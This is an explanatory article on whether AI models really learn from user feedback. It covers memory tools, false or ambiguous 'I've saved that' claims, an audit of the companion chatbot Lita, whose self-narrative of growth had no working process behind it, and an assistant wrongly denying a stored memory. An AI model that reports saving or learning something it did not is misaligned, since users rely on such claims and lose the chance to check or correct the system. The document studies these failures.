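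Formatting habits can also change. In a small manual test of Claude models, *Test Before You Deploy* (2026) found that some versions added explanations when the prompt asked for code only, and one wrote JavaScript instead of Python. Users often correct such behaviour.

Goyal and Ray tested what happens when a new model takes over an old model's notes. Llama-3.1-8B answered 37.6% of questions correctly from notes it had written itself. Qwen2.5-7B answered only 33.9% correctly from the same notes, compared with 47.2% from its own. When Llama used Qwen's notes, it answered 47.5% correctly, about the same as Qwen had. When the system stored facts in a fixed format instead of free text, each model did about as well with the other's records as with its own. The questions were about facts, so the effect on a working rule could be larger or smaller.

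The user may not know that the model has changed. *A Calibrated Instrument* reports that Kirgis and colleagues tested ChatGPT-5 twice, two months apart, and found that the balance of harmful to helpful behaviour in long conversations had reversed, although the model name was the same.

### What a developer could truthfully say

A developer could truthfully reply to the consultant's thumbs-down: "We may review this conversation and use it to train a future model. Your rating hasn't changed the model you're using, and we can't tell you whether it will affect later answers. If you want euros in your client reports, you can save that as an instruction."

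When a developer releases a new version, it could report what feedback had changed for users as a group, as Cursor did. It could also tell users that the model is different and list its known weaknesses. OpenAI promised to do both, even for subtle updates, after it withdrew its GPT-4o update. The consultant would then know to check the currency in the next report.

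## When an assistant says it has learned, is that true?

On the day of the correction, the consultant hears only from the assistant, not the developer. The assistant might say "I've saved that", "I won't use dollars again" or "Working with you has changed how I write reports." In each case it claims to have learned, but each claim needs different evidence.

| What the assistant writes | What would verify it | Who can check |
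|---|---|---|
| "I've saved that" | A note in the product's memory | The user, if the product shows its notes |
| "I won't use dollars again" | Euros in later client reports, without a reminder | The user, over time |
| "Working with you has changed how I write reports" | Records of what changed inside the system, and whether it affects the reports | Usually only the developer |

"I've saved that" is the easiest claim of learning to check, because it depends only on whether the assistant saved the correction. If a user asks for reports in euros and the assistant saves a note of this, the claim is true even if the next report comes out in dollars.

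"I won't use dollars again" is a prediction, and one client report in dollars would refute it.

The claim to have changed is the hardest to interpret. It's false if it means that the conversation altered the model's weights. It could be true in a looser sense if the product has saved notes that now affect the assistant's work, though reading the notes isn't enough to tell whether they affect it.

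### How a false claim gets into a reply

A language model writes text that is likely to follow the text before it. When people apologise, they often promise to do better, so a model trained on their writing can produce the same promise whether or not the product can improve. Training on users' ratings could make these promises more common, since people may well prefer replies that include them.

Saving a note and telling the user it was saved are separate steps. OpenAI's Model Spec (2025), a public document on how its models should behave, describes how a model uses a tool. The model writes a message addressed to the tool, the tool's response goes into the conversation, and the model runs again. "I've saved that" is ordinary text addressed to the user, so the model can write it without calling the memory tool.

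The model can also write the confirmation before it calls the tool, when nothing has been saved yet. If the tool then returns an error, the model can correct itself only if the program passes the error on. If the tool returns nothing useful, the model has no evidence of whether the save worked.

When a product such as ChatGPT or Codex uses a background process to choose what to keep after a conversation, the assistant has no result to report when it replies. If it says "I'll remember that," it is guessing what that process will choose.

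In *Fails to update memory even though it says it has*, a thread on OpenAI's community forum, a user wanted ChatGPT to revise any text pasted without a question. ChatGPT said it had added this to its memory, but the user found that it hadn't. It did follow the instruction for the rest of the conversation, so the claim would have looked true to anyone who didn't check the memory.

Another person in the thread pointed out that ChatGPT displays a small message in the chat when it really saves something, and suggested that the memory might be full. Others thought it was a bug. The thread seems to be about ChatGPT's older list of saved memories. We can't tell from it how often ChatGPT falsely claimed to have saved something, because people whose notes were saved had little reason to post. Measuring that would require comparing many such claims with what ChatGPT had actually stored.

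Some replies are ambiguous rather than false. According to one person in the thread, ChatGPT may say that it has "collected" a web address when the address is only in the conversation. "Noted" has the same problem, because the consultant could easily take it to mean that the rule about euros will last.

The consultant could ask, "Did you really save that?" The answer is more reliable if the assistant checks its notes first, because an assistant that relies on the conversation may just repeat the claim it made there.

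Models aren't very good at checking their own statements about users, either. In *The Personalization Mirage*, Sun, Zhang and Sheng (2026) gave 12 models three facts about each of 150 fictional people and set them tasks such as writing a dating profile or describing the person's apartment. A judge model found that 35–49% of each model's claims about the person were stereotypes or inventions. When the models checked their own answers, Qwen3-8B flagged 13.0% of its claims, compared with the judge's 48.7%, and GPT-4o-mini flagged 20.1%, compared with the judge's 45.1%.

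Among the 12 models, those that admitted to less invention tended to have invented more, although the sample is too small to be confident of this. A model's audit was somewhat useful for sorting its own claims. It ranked an unsupported claim above a supported one 58–83% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The tasks practically invited invention and didn't involve saving anything, but the results are still a reason to look at the notes instead of asking the assistant about them.

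### What an audit of one companion found

Checking a claim about an internal process requires access to the program and its logs. Ikeda and Ishikawa had both for *Where the Evidence Lives* (2026), because they audited Lita, a companion chatbot they had built themselves. Lita had a childlike persona, ran on the workplace messaging app Slack, and often started conversations. Nine of the researchers' colleagues at a Japanese company, all IT consultants, used it for about a month.

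The researchers compared Lita's claims about itself with its users' opinions of those claims, the log of everything it had written to memory, and the source code. They classed each claim as supported, contradicted or unresolved. A claim was unresolved if nobody had audited it or the records were inconclusive.

Lita had three layers of lasting memory. One held facts about each user. Another, the user model, held observations about each user's patterns of behaviour. The third, the self-narrative, held first-person notes about what Lita had "noticed" in itself, including how it was changing.

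The user model and the self-narrative were supposed to build up evidence. Each new note started with a confidence of 0.3. If a later note matched an earlier one, the program would raise the earlier note's confidence by 0.1 instead of storing a duplicate. If the later note contradicted it, the program would lower that confidence. A note counted as settled once it reached 0.7, after four matches.

None of this ever happened. The program counted two notes as a match if they shared at least three words, and it found the words by splitting each note at the spaces. Japanese text doesn't normally have spaces between words, so the program treated each note as a single long word. Among the 50 notes left in the self-narrative at the end, no two shared even one "word".

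| Memory layer | Notes written | Notes kept | Did the accumulation step run? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facts about users | 253 | 253 | Yes |
| User model | 402 | 106 | No |
| Self-narrative | 184 | 50 | No |

Every note in the two failed layers still had a confidence of 0.3 at the end, and the program had flagged no contradictions. So if a user had corrected something in the user model, the correction couldn't have weakened the old note. The design also included a weekly step to condense the self-narrative, but nothing in the code started it.

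The user model had space for only 12 notes per person. Because all the notes had equal confidence, the program discarded the oldest one whenever it ran out of room. It kept 12 of 61 notes for the participant who talked most and 10 of 15 for the one who talked least. The small limit caused some of this loss and would have been a problem even if matching had worked, but merging duplicates would have saved some space.

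Nothing in Lita's replies revealed the failure. Users could enter a command to list what Lita remembered about them, but the list didn't show what it had discarded or whether repeated evidence had strengthened any note. The researchers also missed it at first. They checked their questionnaire against the stored self-narrative in April 2026 but discovered only four months later that its accumulation step had never run.

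### Which of Lita's claims users believed

After the month, the nine users answered a questionnaire about Lita. It included seven statements summarising the self-narrative, and users compared these statements with the Lita they had met. Each percentage in the table is an average position on the rating scale, so 50% is the midpoint.

| Claim | Users' response | What the audit found |
|---|---|---|
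| Lita is sensitive to sound and rhythm | 72.2% | Supported by its messages |
| Lita remembered what we talked about before | 66.7% | Supported: every saved fact survived |
| Lita understood my interests | 50.0% | Unresolved: accumulation never ran, but some notes still reached the model |
| Lita understood me | 24.1% | Unresolved |
| Lita feels itself changing and growing through its conversations | One of nine agreed | The designed process never ran; change by another route is unresolved |

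Users agreed most often with statements about Lita's style. Four of the seven statements were about style, such as that Lita finds unusual meaning in small everyday events, and users agreed with these 72% of the time. The transcripts support the style statement about sound. Words related to sound appeared in 18.2% of the messages with which Lita started or resumed a conversation and in 3.5% of users' messages, although Lita's messages were also about twice as long. The researchers didn't check the other three style statements.

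The remaining three statements were about Lita's relationship to other people, and users agreed with those only 22% of the time. Five of the nine users neither agreed nor disagreed that Lita was changing through its conversations, and four picked that statement as the least representative of the seven.

The users were right to be wary of that claim, but they hadn't detected the fault in the code. They barely knew Lita. Seven typically spent less than five minutes on a conversation, and six described the relationship as "someone I don't really know yet". They might have doubted that they had changed Lita even if its memory had worked perfectly.

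Ikeda and Ishikawa's explanation is that users can check a claim when the evidence is in the assistant's behaviour or in themselves. Memory is harder to judge because a user notices when Lita recalls a detail and may notice when it forgets one, but won't notice the loss of an observation that never came up. The researchers suspect that users credited the failed layers with what the working one did.

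The ratings fit that explanation but don't establish it. Lita kept about a quarter of its observations about users, and those may have been enough for it to understand some of their interests. A rating at the midpoint could also mean that users had no strong opinion. The questionnaire was anonymous, so the researchers couldn't check whether users had a worse experience if Lita had lost its observations about them.

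### Why Lita described itself as changing

Lita's claims to have changed came largely from its instructions. The self-narrative prompt instructed the model to record what it had noticed about itself and gave two opening phrases as examples. Of the 184 notes, 99.5% began with one of those phrases. Ikeda and Ishikawa first thought this wording reflected the model's own style, but withdrew that interpretation after rereading the prompt.

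The claim then became larger in the questionnaire. Claude Opus 4.6 drafted the seven statements from the stored notes, and one of the researchers revised them. Thirty-three notes, each describing a small change, were combined into a single statement that Lita was changing and growing. The eight of nine users who declined to agree with it were therefore judging a summary rather than Lita's own words.

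The researchers also tested what the matching step would have done if it had worked, by running all 184 self-narrative notes through it again with GPT-4o deciding which ones matched. When a match required the same specific realisation, the program merged one note. When a match only required that the new note add nothing about Lita's character, the program merged 47, and two notes became settled. Under this looser rule, a note about a washing machine could match one about frozen dumplings, because both might show the same trait.

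Two members of the research team applied these criteria to 100 pairs of notes without seeing the model's answers. They agreed with each other about as often as they would have by chance. Using their judgments to adjust for GPT-4o's errors raised the estimated share of merged notes from about a quarter to between a third and three fifths. So even someone with every log and the full source code might struggle to say how much Lita would have "changed". The test also reused notes from the faulty system, and a working memory would have led to different ones.

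The study involved one system, one language and nine people who worked with the system's creators. It had no comparison group, and some of the questionnaire's scales were unreliable. The study can't show how often commercial assistants have faults like this, but it shows that an assistant can keep producing fluent notes about its own growth while the process meant to support those notes isn't running. Ikeda and Ishikawa recommend that systems with memory report how many notes they write, merge and keep as routinely as they report response times.

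### When an assistant denies a memory it has

An assistant can also wrongly say that it has no memory. One developer runs a personal assistant with stored memory and keeps a copy of everything the model receives. In August 2026, the developer mentioned having finished a course on AI safety. The assistant replied that it hadn't known this and had no memory of previous conversations. But the model's context included a message the developer had written about the course six days earlier, labeled as coming from a past conversation. About 20 hours later, the same assistant brought up its retrieved memories without being asked.

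The developer searched 88 calls in which the model had received memories and found this one denial. The search looked for particular phrases, so it may have missed denials worded differently. The case illustrates the problem, but one system's logs can't show how common it is among assistants in general.

The logs don't show the cause. The model may have overlooked the message in a long context, or it may not treat inserted notes as its own memory. It may also have produced a stock phrase, which is more plausible because the developer had added "I don't know if you knew that". The developer couldn't rule out that the model had concealed the memory, but considered this the least supported explanation.

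Part of the reply was true of the model alone, since its weights held nothing from earlier conversations. But the assistant also said that it was learning everything now, which was false because the product had given it the old message. This is Lin's confusion between the model and the whole system, coming from the assistant instead of the user.

Yuan, Su and Yao (2026) measured a related error in a test of 1,540 questions with nine memory configurations. In 0.4–1.4% of cases, the model's answer contradicted a memory it had retrieved, for example by giving April when the memory recorded March. Such an answer gets a fact wrong but doesn't deny that the memory exists.

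If the assistant says it has no note of a rule when it does, the consultant may enter the euro rule again and end up with two notes, or assume that an old rule about dollars is gone.

The assistant's notes can also be wrong about what happened. Earlier on the day of the denial, a logging program in the same system recorded a refusal that never took place. The assistant treated the record as its own memory and added details. A note that supports an assistant's claim is therefore good evidence that the system saved something, but weaker evidence that the event occurred.

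### What developers tell their models to say

Developers can use a system prompt to give a model rules about what it says about its own learning. *Highlights from the Claude 4 system prompt* (Willison, 2025) reproduces an explicit rule from Anthropic's May 2025 prompt for Claude 4. If a user seemed unhappy with Claude or was rude to it, Claude was supposed to respond normally, then explain that it "cannot retain or learn from the current conversation" and mention that the user could press the thumbs-down button to send feedback to Anthropic.

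This rule would have stopped many empty promises, but a consultant who made the correction politely might never have triggered it. Its disclaimer is also outdated, because Claude now saves notes during a chat, so "cannot retain" would be false for a user with memory turned on. If a developer adds memory to a product and leaves such a line in the prompt, the assistant will follow it and deny having memories. A model might also learn to deny having memory from older assistants' disclaimers in its training data.

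The 2025 prompt also had a rule that Claude should think an issue through before acknowledging a mistake, since users sometimes make errors themselves. Without a rule like this, an assistant could accept a wrong correction and promise to remember it.

*Claude's new system prompt really doesn't want to reproduce song lyrics* (Willison, 2026) quotes a passage on the tone of apologies from the September 2026 prompt for Claude Fable 5.1. The passage instructs Claude to avoid excessive apology and self-criticism when a user is needlessly rude, and to "acknowledge what went wrong, stay on the problem". Shorter apologies may leave less room for promises, but the passage doesn't instruct Claude to check that a note exists before saying it has saved one.

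Other instructions might tell Claude what to say after it saves a correction. When Willison asked Fable 5.1 about a tool that the published prompt doesn't mention, Claude described the rules for using it and said that these rules, like its notes on the memory system, came from separate blocks of instructions. A model's account of its own context may be wrong, but this one is consistent with the tool's absence from the published prompt. If Claude is right, outsiders can't read any instructions Anthropic gives it about what to say after saving a correction.

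Anthropic's *System prompts* explains that the published prompts apply to Claude's website and mobile apps, but that updates to them don't apply to the API, which other companies use to build products on Claude. Those products could follow quite different rules. Willison (2026) wrote in April that Anthropic was the only major AI lab to publish the system prompts for its chat products.

OpenAI's Model Spec sets out general principles. The October 2025 version says the assistant should be forthright about its "knowledge, confidence, capabilities, and actions", especially where the truth might surprise the user or matter to them. Saving a note is an action, so an assistant would break this rule if it said "I've saved that" when it knew it hadn't. The Spec also says the assistant should be explicit when it can't fulfil an instruction. In a product without memory, that would include a user's request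 to use euros "from now on".

One of the Spec's examples is similar to the problem of promises. A user asks for a poem in which every line has exactly 9 or 13 syllables. In the approved reply, the assistant writes the poem, says it has tried to get the syllables right and suggests that the user double-check them. The same poem without the warning counts as a violation, because the assistant is very unsure that it has followed the instruction. An assistant that often breaks saved rules could reasonably give a similar warning about the currency in future reports.

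However, OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes truthfulness as a default that users and developers can override with an explicit instruction. A company could build a companion on an OpenAI model and instruct it to tell users that they have changed it. Under the Spec, the model should comply, although the Spec warns that using a model's output to mislead people may violate OpenAI's usage policies.

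In August 2026, OpenAI added a section titled "Be clear about capabilities and limits" to the Spec, according to its *Model Release Notes*. OpenAI describes the Spec as a target, not a claim that its models already behave this way. It also says the Spec covers the model, not the whole product, which includes features such as memory. A model could follow every rule about honesty and accurately report that it had saved a note, and the product could still lose the note the following week.

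### Is "I'll remember" a lie, an error or a courtesy?

The Model Spec treats lying as intentionally saying something untrue or deliberately withholding something that would change the user's understanding. By that standard, whether an assistant is lying when it says it has learned depends on what information the model had when it said so.

If a model writes "I'll remember that" just after its memory tool has returned an error, or when, according to the system prompt, the product keeps nothing between conversations, it is contradicting information in its own context. This is the closest case to a lie. It's hard to say whether a language model can intend to deceive, but a developer can treat the reply as a serious fault without settling that question.

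If the tool reported success and the product later lost the note, the false claim is an error, because the model had good grounds for what it wrote. Lita's case is similar, because nothing in the model's context would have shown that the matching step never ran.

Often the model has no information about whether it has learned, because it hasn't called a tool or because a background process will determine that later. Saying that it has learned doesn't contradict anything it has received, but it has no basis for sounding certain. The Spec tells the assistant to express doubt whenever doing so would or should affect what the user does, which fits this case well.

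The Spec doesn't allow white lies told to make someone feel better, so courtesy doesn't justify a false promise to remember, even though people say "I'll remember that" without writing anything down and listeners usually know how much weight to give it. The Spec does allow some pleasantries, such as a natural answer to "how are you?", when the reply is unlikely to make the user think the model is human.

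"I'll remember that" may be harmless after a story about the consultant's holiday. But if the assistant says it after a correction, a consultant who believes it has no reason to put the rule in the settings and may stop checking the currency. An assistant shouldn't treat the promise as a courtesy when the user is likely to rely on it.

The promise is also unusual because the model that writes it can't keep it on its own. The developer has much better information than the model about whether the product will store the rule and retrieve it later. If the developer knows that false promises are common, "error" seems too generous a word for its part in them.

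An assistant with a memory tool could wait for the tool to confirm the save and then write: "I've changed this draft to euros and saved a note saying 'Use euros in client reports.' You can check the note in your settings." Without such a tool, it could write: "I'll use euros for the rest of this conversation, but I can't carry the rule into a new one." Even in the first reply, the assistant doesn't promise that next month's report will be in euros.

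## Can users tell whether their feedback changed anything?

A consultant who doesn't take the assistant's word for it will probably have an impression of whether it has improved after reading a few more of its reports, but such impressions aren't very reliable. In experiments, people have thought systems got better or worse when nothing had changed, and have accepted updates that made a system worse.

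### What people see when nothing has changed

In *Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback Affects Perceived Accuracy and Trust*, Honeycutt, Nourani and Ragan (2026) asked people to review the output of AI systems that never learned anything. Participants estimated the system's accuracy after each of three rounds. Every system was right 80% of the time in each round, so any trend in the estimates was a mistake.

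In one experiment, participants reviewed images in which a system had supposedly drawn boxes around human faces. Some only marked each result as right or wrong, while others also deleted wrong boxes and drew missing ones. The researchers told some people in each group that the system would use their feedback to update itself between rounds, and made them wait 45 seconds while it supposedly did so. They told the rest that their answers were for quality control.

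The other two experiments used passages from history and computer science textbooks. A system guessed the subject of each passage and listed the five words that had contributed most to its guess. One group gave no feedback, another corrected the guesses and rated the words, and a third also chose better words. The researchers told the second and third groups that the system was learning from their feedback.

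The last column of the table gives generalised eta squared, which measures how much of the variation in people's estimates goes with the round.

| What participants reviewed | People | Estimated accuracy from first round to last | Variation linked to the round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faces in images | 107 | Fell | 2.2% |
| Textbook passages, in a fixed order | 144 | Rose | 16.6% |
| Textbook passages, in varied orders | 94 | Rose | 4.5% |

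The fixed order may have made the system look better in later rounds, since the rise was smaller in the experiment that varied the order. But the difference could also be due to the participants, who were paid online workers in the fixed-order experiment and computer science students in the other.

The imagined trends don't seem to come from people's belief that their feedback taught the system. In the image experiment, telling people that the system was updating made no significant difference to their estimates. In the text experiments, people who gave no feedback perceived about as much improvement as those who did.

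Honeycutt and colleagues suggest that the type of error matters. A box that misses a face is plainly wrong, and people may remember such errors. The choice of five words is partly a matter of opinion, so people may have gradually accepted the system's reasoning. The experiments didn't test this explanation directly, and the tasks differed in other ways. For example, only the text system gave reasons for its answers.

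Correcting errors in detail also seems to leave a worse impression than just marking them. People who redrew the boxes were more likely to think the system had changed for the worse, although the effect was small. The paper's abstract says that this kind of feedback also lowered trust, but the difference wasn't significant in this experiment. The team had found lower trust in an earlier study, which supplied the data for two of the four groups.

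The consultant can easily see whether a single report is in euros. It's harder to judge a trend, especially in tone. If the consultant has asked for less formal writing, later reports might seem better just because the consultant has got used to them. After an afternoon of fixing currencies, the consultant might feel that the assistant is getting worse when its error rate is the same. The experimental sessions averaged only 11 to 24 minutes, so they can't show how impressions change over months of use.

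### Feedback buttons with little visible effect

Social media and video sites had this problem before AI assistants did. They offer buttons for rejecting unwanted recommendations, but users can't see what their feed would have looked like if they hadn't clicked. In *Beyond Explicit and Implicit*, a 2025 interview study, 21 participants said they marked posts as "Not interested", and some found that platforms didn't respond effectively or immediately.

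*The Illusion of Control* describes two studies of settings for a social media feed. Viewers were more satisfied when the settings were present, whether or not they worked. When the feed didn't match their expectations, they often blamed themselves. Similarly, a consultant might think they had worded the euro rule badly when in fact the product had never saved it.

In a study for Mozilla, *Does This Button Work?*, Ricks and McCrosky (2022) tested YouTube's feedback buttons. Their 22,722 volunteers installed a browser extension that added a "Stop Recommending" button to videos and randomly assigned each person to a group. In four groups, the button sent YouTube one of its own feedback signals, such as "Dislike" or "Not interested". In a control group, it sent nothing. Research assistants then judged whether later recommendations were too similar to videos people had rejected.

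The study needed a control group because unwanted recommendations can decline without any feedback. According to Mozilla's *Meager and inadequate*, they became less common over the following weeks, perhaps because popular videos changed or because YouTube's estimate of a person's interests fades over time. Someone whose button did nothing could therefore have seen fewer unwanted videos and credited the button.

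Many users made the opposite mistake and felt that the controls changed nothing, although each had some effect. One participant said, "The algorithm seems incapable of remembering a lesson for very long."

A follow-up, *How to Train Your YouTube Recommender to Avoid Unwanted Videos* (Liu, Wu and Resnick, 2023), found much larger effects for some of the same buttons. Automated accounts watched 40 videos on one topic, then tried up to 40 times to remove that topic from their recommendations. The paper also includes a survey of YouTube users in the United States. The table compares the results of the two tests with respondents' ratings of the buttons they had used.

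| Button | Unwanted recommendations prevented, Mozilla | Topic removed from homepage, Liu and colleagues | Users' rating out of 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Don't recommend channel | 43% | 49% | 4.10 |
| Remove from watch history | 29% | 77% | 3.76 |
| Not interested | 11% | 88% | 3.42 |
| Dislike | 12% | 30–45% | 2.52 |

The automated accounts were more persistent than most people would be. They used one button repeatedly against one topic, while Mozilla's volunteers chose which videos to reject and otherwise watched as usual. Even for the automated accounts, no button significantly reduced recommendations on the topic beside a video.

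Users gave their highest rating to "Don't recommend channel", although "Not interested" removed far more of the topic in the automated test. This may be because people can check whether the first button worked. After the accounts used it, the rejected channels made up at most 2% of homepage recommendations, but other channels on the same topic still made up 16–24%. A user would notice that the channel had gone and might not connect the remaining videos with the button. "Not interested" has no such definite result to check, and 44% of people in the survey didn't know that button existed.

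In the most recent follow-up, *When 'For You' Isn't For You*, Kaplan, Patel and colleagues (2026) copied a TikTok account's viewing history to other accounts to test different feedback from the same starting point. In one test, cooking videos made up 30.5% of the feed when the account kept watching them, 16% when it skipped them, and 4.75% when it marked them "Not interested".

The change didn't always last. When accounts stopped marking a topic "Not interested" and started watching it again, the topic returned in 5 of 15 runs. It returned in 11 of 15 runs when the accounts had previously only skipped the videos. This was a harsh test, since watching the videos again could reasonably count as a change of mind.

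Kaplan and colleagues point out that a real change can still fall short of what users expect. A similar drop in the consultant's errors, from about 30% of reports to about 5%, would be a large improvement. But one client in twenty would still get prices in dollars, and the consultant might well say the assistant had learned nothing.

### Four ways of presenting an update

Users could judge a change more easily if they saw the old and new behaviour together. Solomon, Amir and Ben-Porat (2025), in *Assessing Policy Updates*, tested this with 280 people and a simple computer game. An agent moved around a grid and gained points for collecting blue and green balls. It lost points for collecting red balls, touching lava or taking extra steps.

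In each of five rounds, participants watched the agent play and corrected moves they disagreed with. The system then chose from a set of agents trained in advance, proposing the one that agreed most with the corrections. The researchers warned participants that the new agent could be worse than the old one.

What happened next depended on the participant's group:

- One group got only a notice that the agent had changed.
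- One watched the old and new agents play the board on which they had just made corrections.
- One watched both agents play a random board.
- One watched both agents play the board where their scores differed most.

The three groups that watched the agents could accept or reject each update. The table compares people who watched the same board to those who watched the board that differed most.

| Measure | Same board | Largest difference |
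|---|---|---|
| Right choice when the update improved play on the corrected board | 89.8% | 77.7% |
| Right choice when the update worsened play across 18 boards | 42.0% | 72.7% |
| Agreement that the display showed how feedback had changed the agent, out of 7 | 5.06 | 4.55 |
| Rating of the agent's skill, where 4 means equal to the participant's own | 3.13 | 3.64 |

People who saw a replay on the same board they had corrected accepted most of the harmful updates. They may have judged the replay quite accurately, because an update could improve play on that board and worsen it on others. In the group that got only a notice, 74% of updates improved play on the corrected board, but only 65% improved it on average across boards. So at least 9% of updates would have looked good in a replay without improving play overall.

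People who saw the same board were also more likely to feel that the display had shown them what their feedback did. Every group that watched the agents was about equally satisfied with the displays overall, so a company that chose its display by asking users which one they liked could easily end up with one that hides harmful changes.

To measure trust, the researchers let participants choose whether to play a final round for a cash bonus themselves or have the agent play it. People who had seen the largest differences chose the agent more often than people who had seen random boards. They also chose it somewhat more often than the other two groups did, but those gaps could be due to chance.

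It matters more whether people trusted the right agents. The largest-difference group was the only one in which people who handed the game to their agent had significantly better agents than people who played it themselves. Its agents also scored highest, averaging 9.77, compared with 9.02 in the random-board group and 8.11 in the notice group. The notice group couldn't reject updates, though, so its low score doesn't show how well people judge a change from a notice alone.

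### Does this apply to assistants?

The percentages probably don't apply to an assistant that writes client reports. The game has a known scoring rule, so a program can calculate which board shows the largest difference. Client reports have no such rule, and the largest difference between two of them might be trivial, such as the layout of a heading. Reading two reports also takes much more effort than watching two short games. In addition, an assistant may answer the same request differently each time.

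The reason for the result seems to apply more generally. Replaying a corrected case shows only whether the correction works in that case, so an assistant can pass the test and still handle other cases badly. The consultant already saw such a replay in the first conversation, when the assistant converted the table to euros. The consultant would learn more from seeing how the assistant handles a new report for a client in Chicago, or an internal budget that should stay in dollars.

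### What could a product show?

The table lists several ways a product could show evidence of a change, assuming that the program produces each display from its own records. If the model writes the display, it is just another claim that the model has learned.

| Display | What it proves | What it leaves unproved | Attention it costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Save notice | The program stored something | Whether the note is accurate and will affect later work | A glance |
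| Readable change to the memory file | What the new note says and what it replaced | Whether the model will receive and follow it | Seconds for one note, minutes for a long list |
| Note that a reply used a past correction | The correction reached the model for this reply | Whether it changed the reply | A glance at every reply |
| Before-and-after answer to a fresh request | The answers differed in this case with and without the correction | Whether the difference is reliable and other requests will come out right | Reading two answers |
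| Log of checks passed and failed | What the checks found in real work | Whether the checks are right, and whether the correction made the difference | Very little until a check fails |

A save notice is worth having because it takes little effort to provide, but users can read too much into it. If a consultant asks for euros in client reports, "Memory updated" would look the same whether the assistant had saved "Use euros in client reports" or "Use euros". Quoting the saved note would let the consultant catch the missing restriction at once. The product also needs to announce a failed save, since users may not notice the missing message.

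### Reviewing a change to the notes

A new note may conflict with old ones, so a useful display has to show more than the line the assistant added. *Semantic Commit* (Vaithilingam, Kim and colleagues, 2025) describes a tool for this, called SemanticCommit. When a user adds information to a list of notes, the tool highlights notes that may conflict with it, explains why, and can suggest edits.

In one example, a student tells a financial assistant about investing in cryptocurrency. Because Warren Buffett avoids cryptocurrency, the tool flags an older note that the student likes his investment strategies. When the consultant adds the euro rule, a similar tool might flag an old note about adding American sales tax, which a display of only the changed line would not show.

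The researchers had 12 people add new information to lists of 30 notes, using SemanticCommit for one list and ChatGPT's Canvas for another. Canvas is a document editor where users can ask ChatGPT to make changes. One list held an assistant's memories of a user, and the other was a design document for a game.

In 18 cases, Canvas failed to find any conflicts, and in nine of those the participant accepted the result without checking further. With SemanticCommit, five people still skipped parts of the list that it hadn't highlighted. Yet eight of the 12 participants had said they didn't trust AI to make changes unless they checked them by hand.

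Users' reactions in earlier trials are a strong reason to flag too much rather than too little. They saw a missed conflict as catastrophic but could dismiss a false alarm after a quick look. The tool therefore flags doubtful cases too, in a paler colour. Compared with a simpler method that gave a model the whole list, it found 1.6 times the share of real conflicts but raised more false alarms. It still missed some, so the display shouldn't imply that the notes are consistent when nothing is highlighted.

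Careful review took longer, with participants averaging 5 minutes 41 seconds per task in SemanticCommit and 4 minutes 7 seconds in Canvas. In SemanticCommit, they made about four individual edits per task, compared with fewer than one in Canvas. They didn't report a significantly higher workload with SemanticCommit, although a study of 12 people could easily miss a moderate difference. Several said that reviewing the conflicts gave them more control.

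The researchers recorded whether people finished in time, not whether they resolved each conflict correctly, so the study doesn't show that the finished lists were more accurate. The researchers also didn't test whether an assistant followed the revised notes.

Few people would spend five minutes reviewing their notes every time they corrected an assistant. For most corrections, a product could show the new note and any note it replaced, and ask users for a fuller review only when it finds a possible conflict. Half the participants chose to look for conflicts before letting the AI change anything, so it would also make sense to show conflicts before the AI rewrites the notes.

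### Showing that a correction affected a reply

Some users want to know when a memory has influenced a reply. One person interviewed by Zhang and colleagues said that the model "has to know why it used this memory", and another said that showing this was "necessary" to make the system less of a black box. Some of those interviewed didn't know that the product has memory settings, and a note beside the reply also reaches users like them.

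This display has a serious weakness because it appears only when the product finds the correction. If the product fails to retrieve the euro rule, the consultant gets a report in dollars, with no sign that a relevant correction was missing. Even when the note appears, the model may have ignored the rule, or it may have used euros for a client in Lisbon without needing the rule.

Using a memory doesn't necessarily improve a reply either. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), 87 people asked questions and judged the answers, some of which used their stored memories. They didn't consistently prefer the answers that used memories, and they liked heavily personalised answers less. Automatic evaluators favoured answers with memories more often than the users did. A developer who counted every visible use of a memory as a success would overestimate how much the feature helps.

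The product could give better evidence that the correction mattered by answering the same new request twice, once with the note and once without it, keeping the model and everything else the same. This would give the consultant a comparison like the one the TikTok researchers got from copied accounts. Comparing this month's report with last month's is less informative, because the client, the request and perhaps the model have changed too.

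The new request should be one the assistant would probably get wrong without the note, such as the Chicago report. The product should also try a request the rule doesn't cover, because a harmful change might show up only there.

Solomon and colleagues recommend pairing a replay of the corrected case with a case that shows a large difference. The replay helps people connect the result with their feedback, and the second case helps them notice harm. For a long report, the product could highlight the lines that differ and keep the full versions available, so the consultant doesn't have to read both in full.

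One pair of answers could mislead, since the assistant might use euros in one run and dollars in the next. The product could run each version several times and report how often each currency appeared. That would use more computation, but only when the consultant saves an important rule or the developer changes the model. If the company picks the examples, it should publish how it picks them, because otherwise it could show only flattering ones.

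### Keeping a record of later work

A log of checks can cover the consultant's real reports over several months. The checks that TellOnce runs on an agent's work could supply the entries. The consultant could then rely on a count instead of an impression, which would help them avoid the kind of false trend that people saw in the experiments by Honeycutt and colleagues.

The log should distinguish a report that was right the first time from one that passed after the program sent it back for revision. Both give the client the right currency, but only the first suggests that the model followed the rule on its own. The log should also count the reports that the program couldn't check. Otherwise, someone reading it could see a string of passes and not realize that many reports went unchecked.

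Even a perfect record can be weak evidence if it's short. Suppose the assistant breaks the rule in a quarter of reports, independently each time. The chance of ten correct reports in a row is then 0.75¹⁰, or about 6%. Ten correct reports therefore make such a high error rate unlikely, but an assistant that breaks the rule in one report out of twenty on average would still get ten in a row right about 60% of the time.

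A log alone can't show that the correction caused the good results, but comparing results from before and after the correction on a few of the logged requests would help settle whether it did.

The log requires almost no attention from the user while every check passes, and this could become a problem. People in the SemanticCommit study skipped notes that the tool hadn't highlighted, and a consultant might likewise stop reading reports that had passed. A check on the currency symbol would pass a report in which the assistant had replaced every dollar sign with a euro sign without converting the amounts.

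## Can an assistant learn the wrong lesson from a correction?

An assistant that kept every correction would also keep the ones it had misunderstood, the ones that were wrong and the ones the user had since dropped. If the consultant's assistant puts an internal budget in euros because of the rule about client reports, it has misunderstood where the rule applies. If the consultant mistakenly changes a correct exchange rate and the assistant uses the wrong rate from then on, it has accepted a false correction. If the consultant drops the euro rule but reports still come out in euros, the assistant has kept a correction that no longer applies. A test that measured only whether corrections still affect the assistant's work would count all three as successes.

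### When a lesson spreads too far

*RLVF* (2024) described this problem when few assistants had lasting memory. It tested ways of adapting models to written feedback and found that models that followed feedback better where it applied also tended to follow it more where it didn't.

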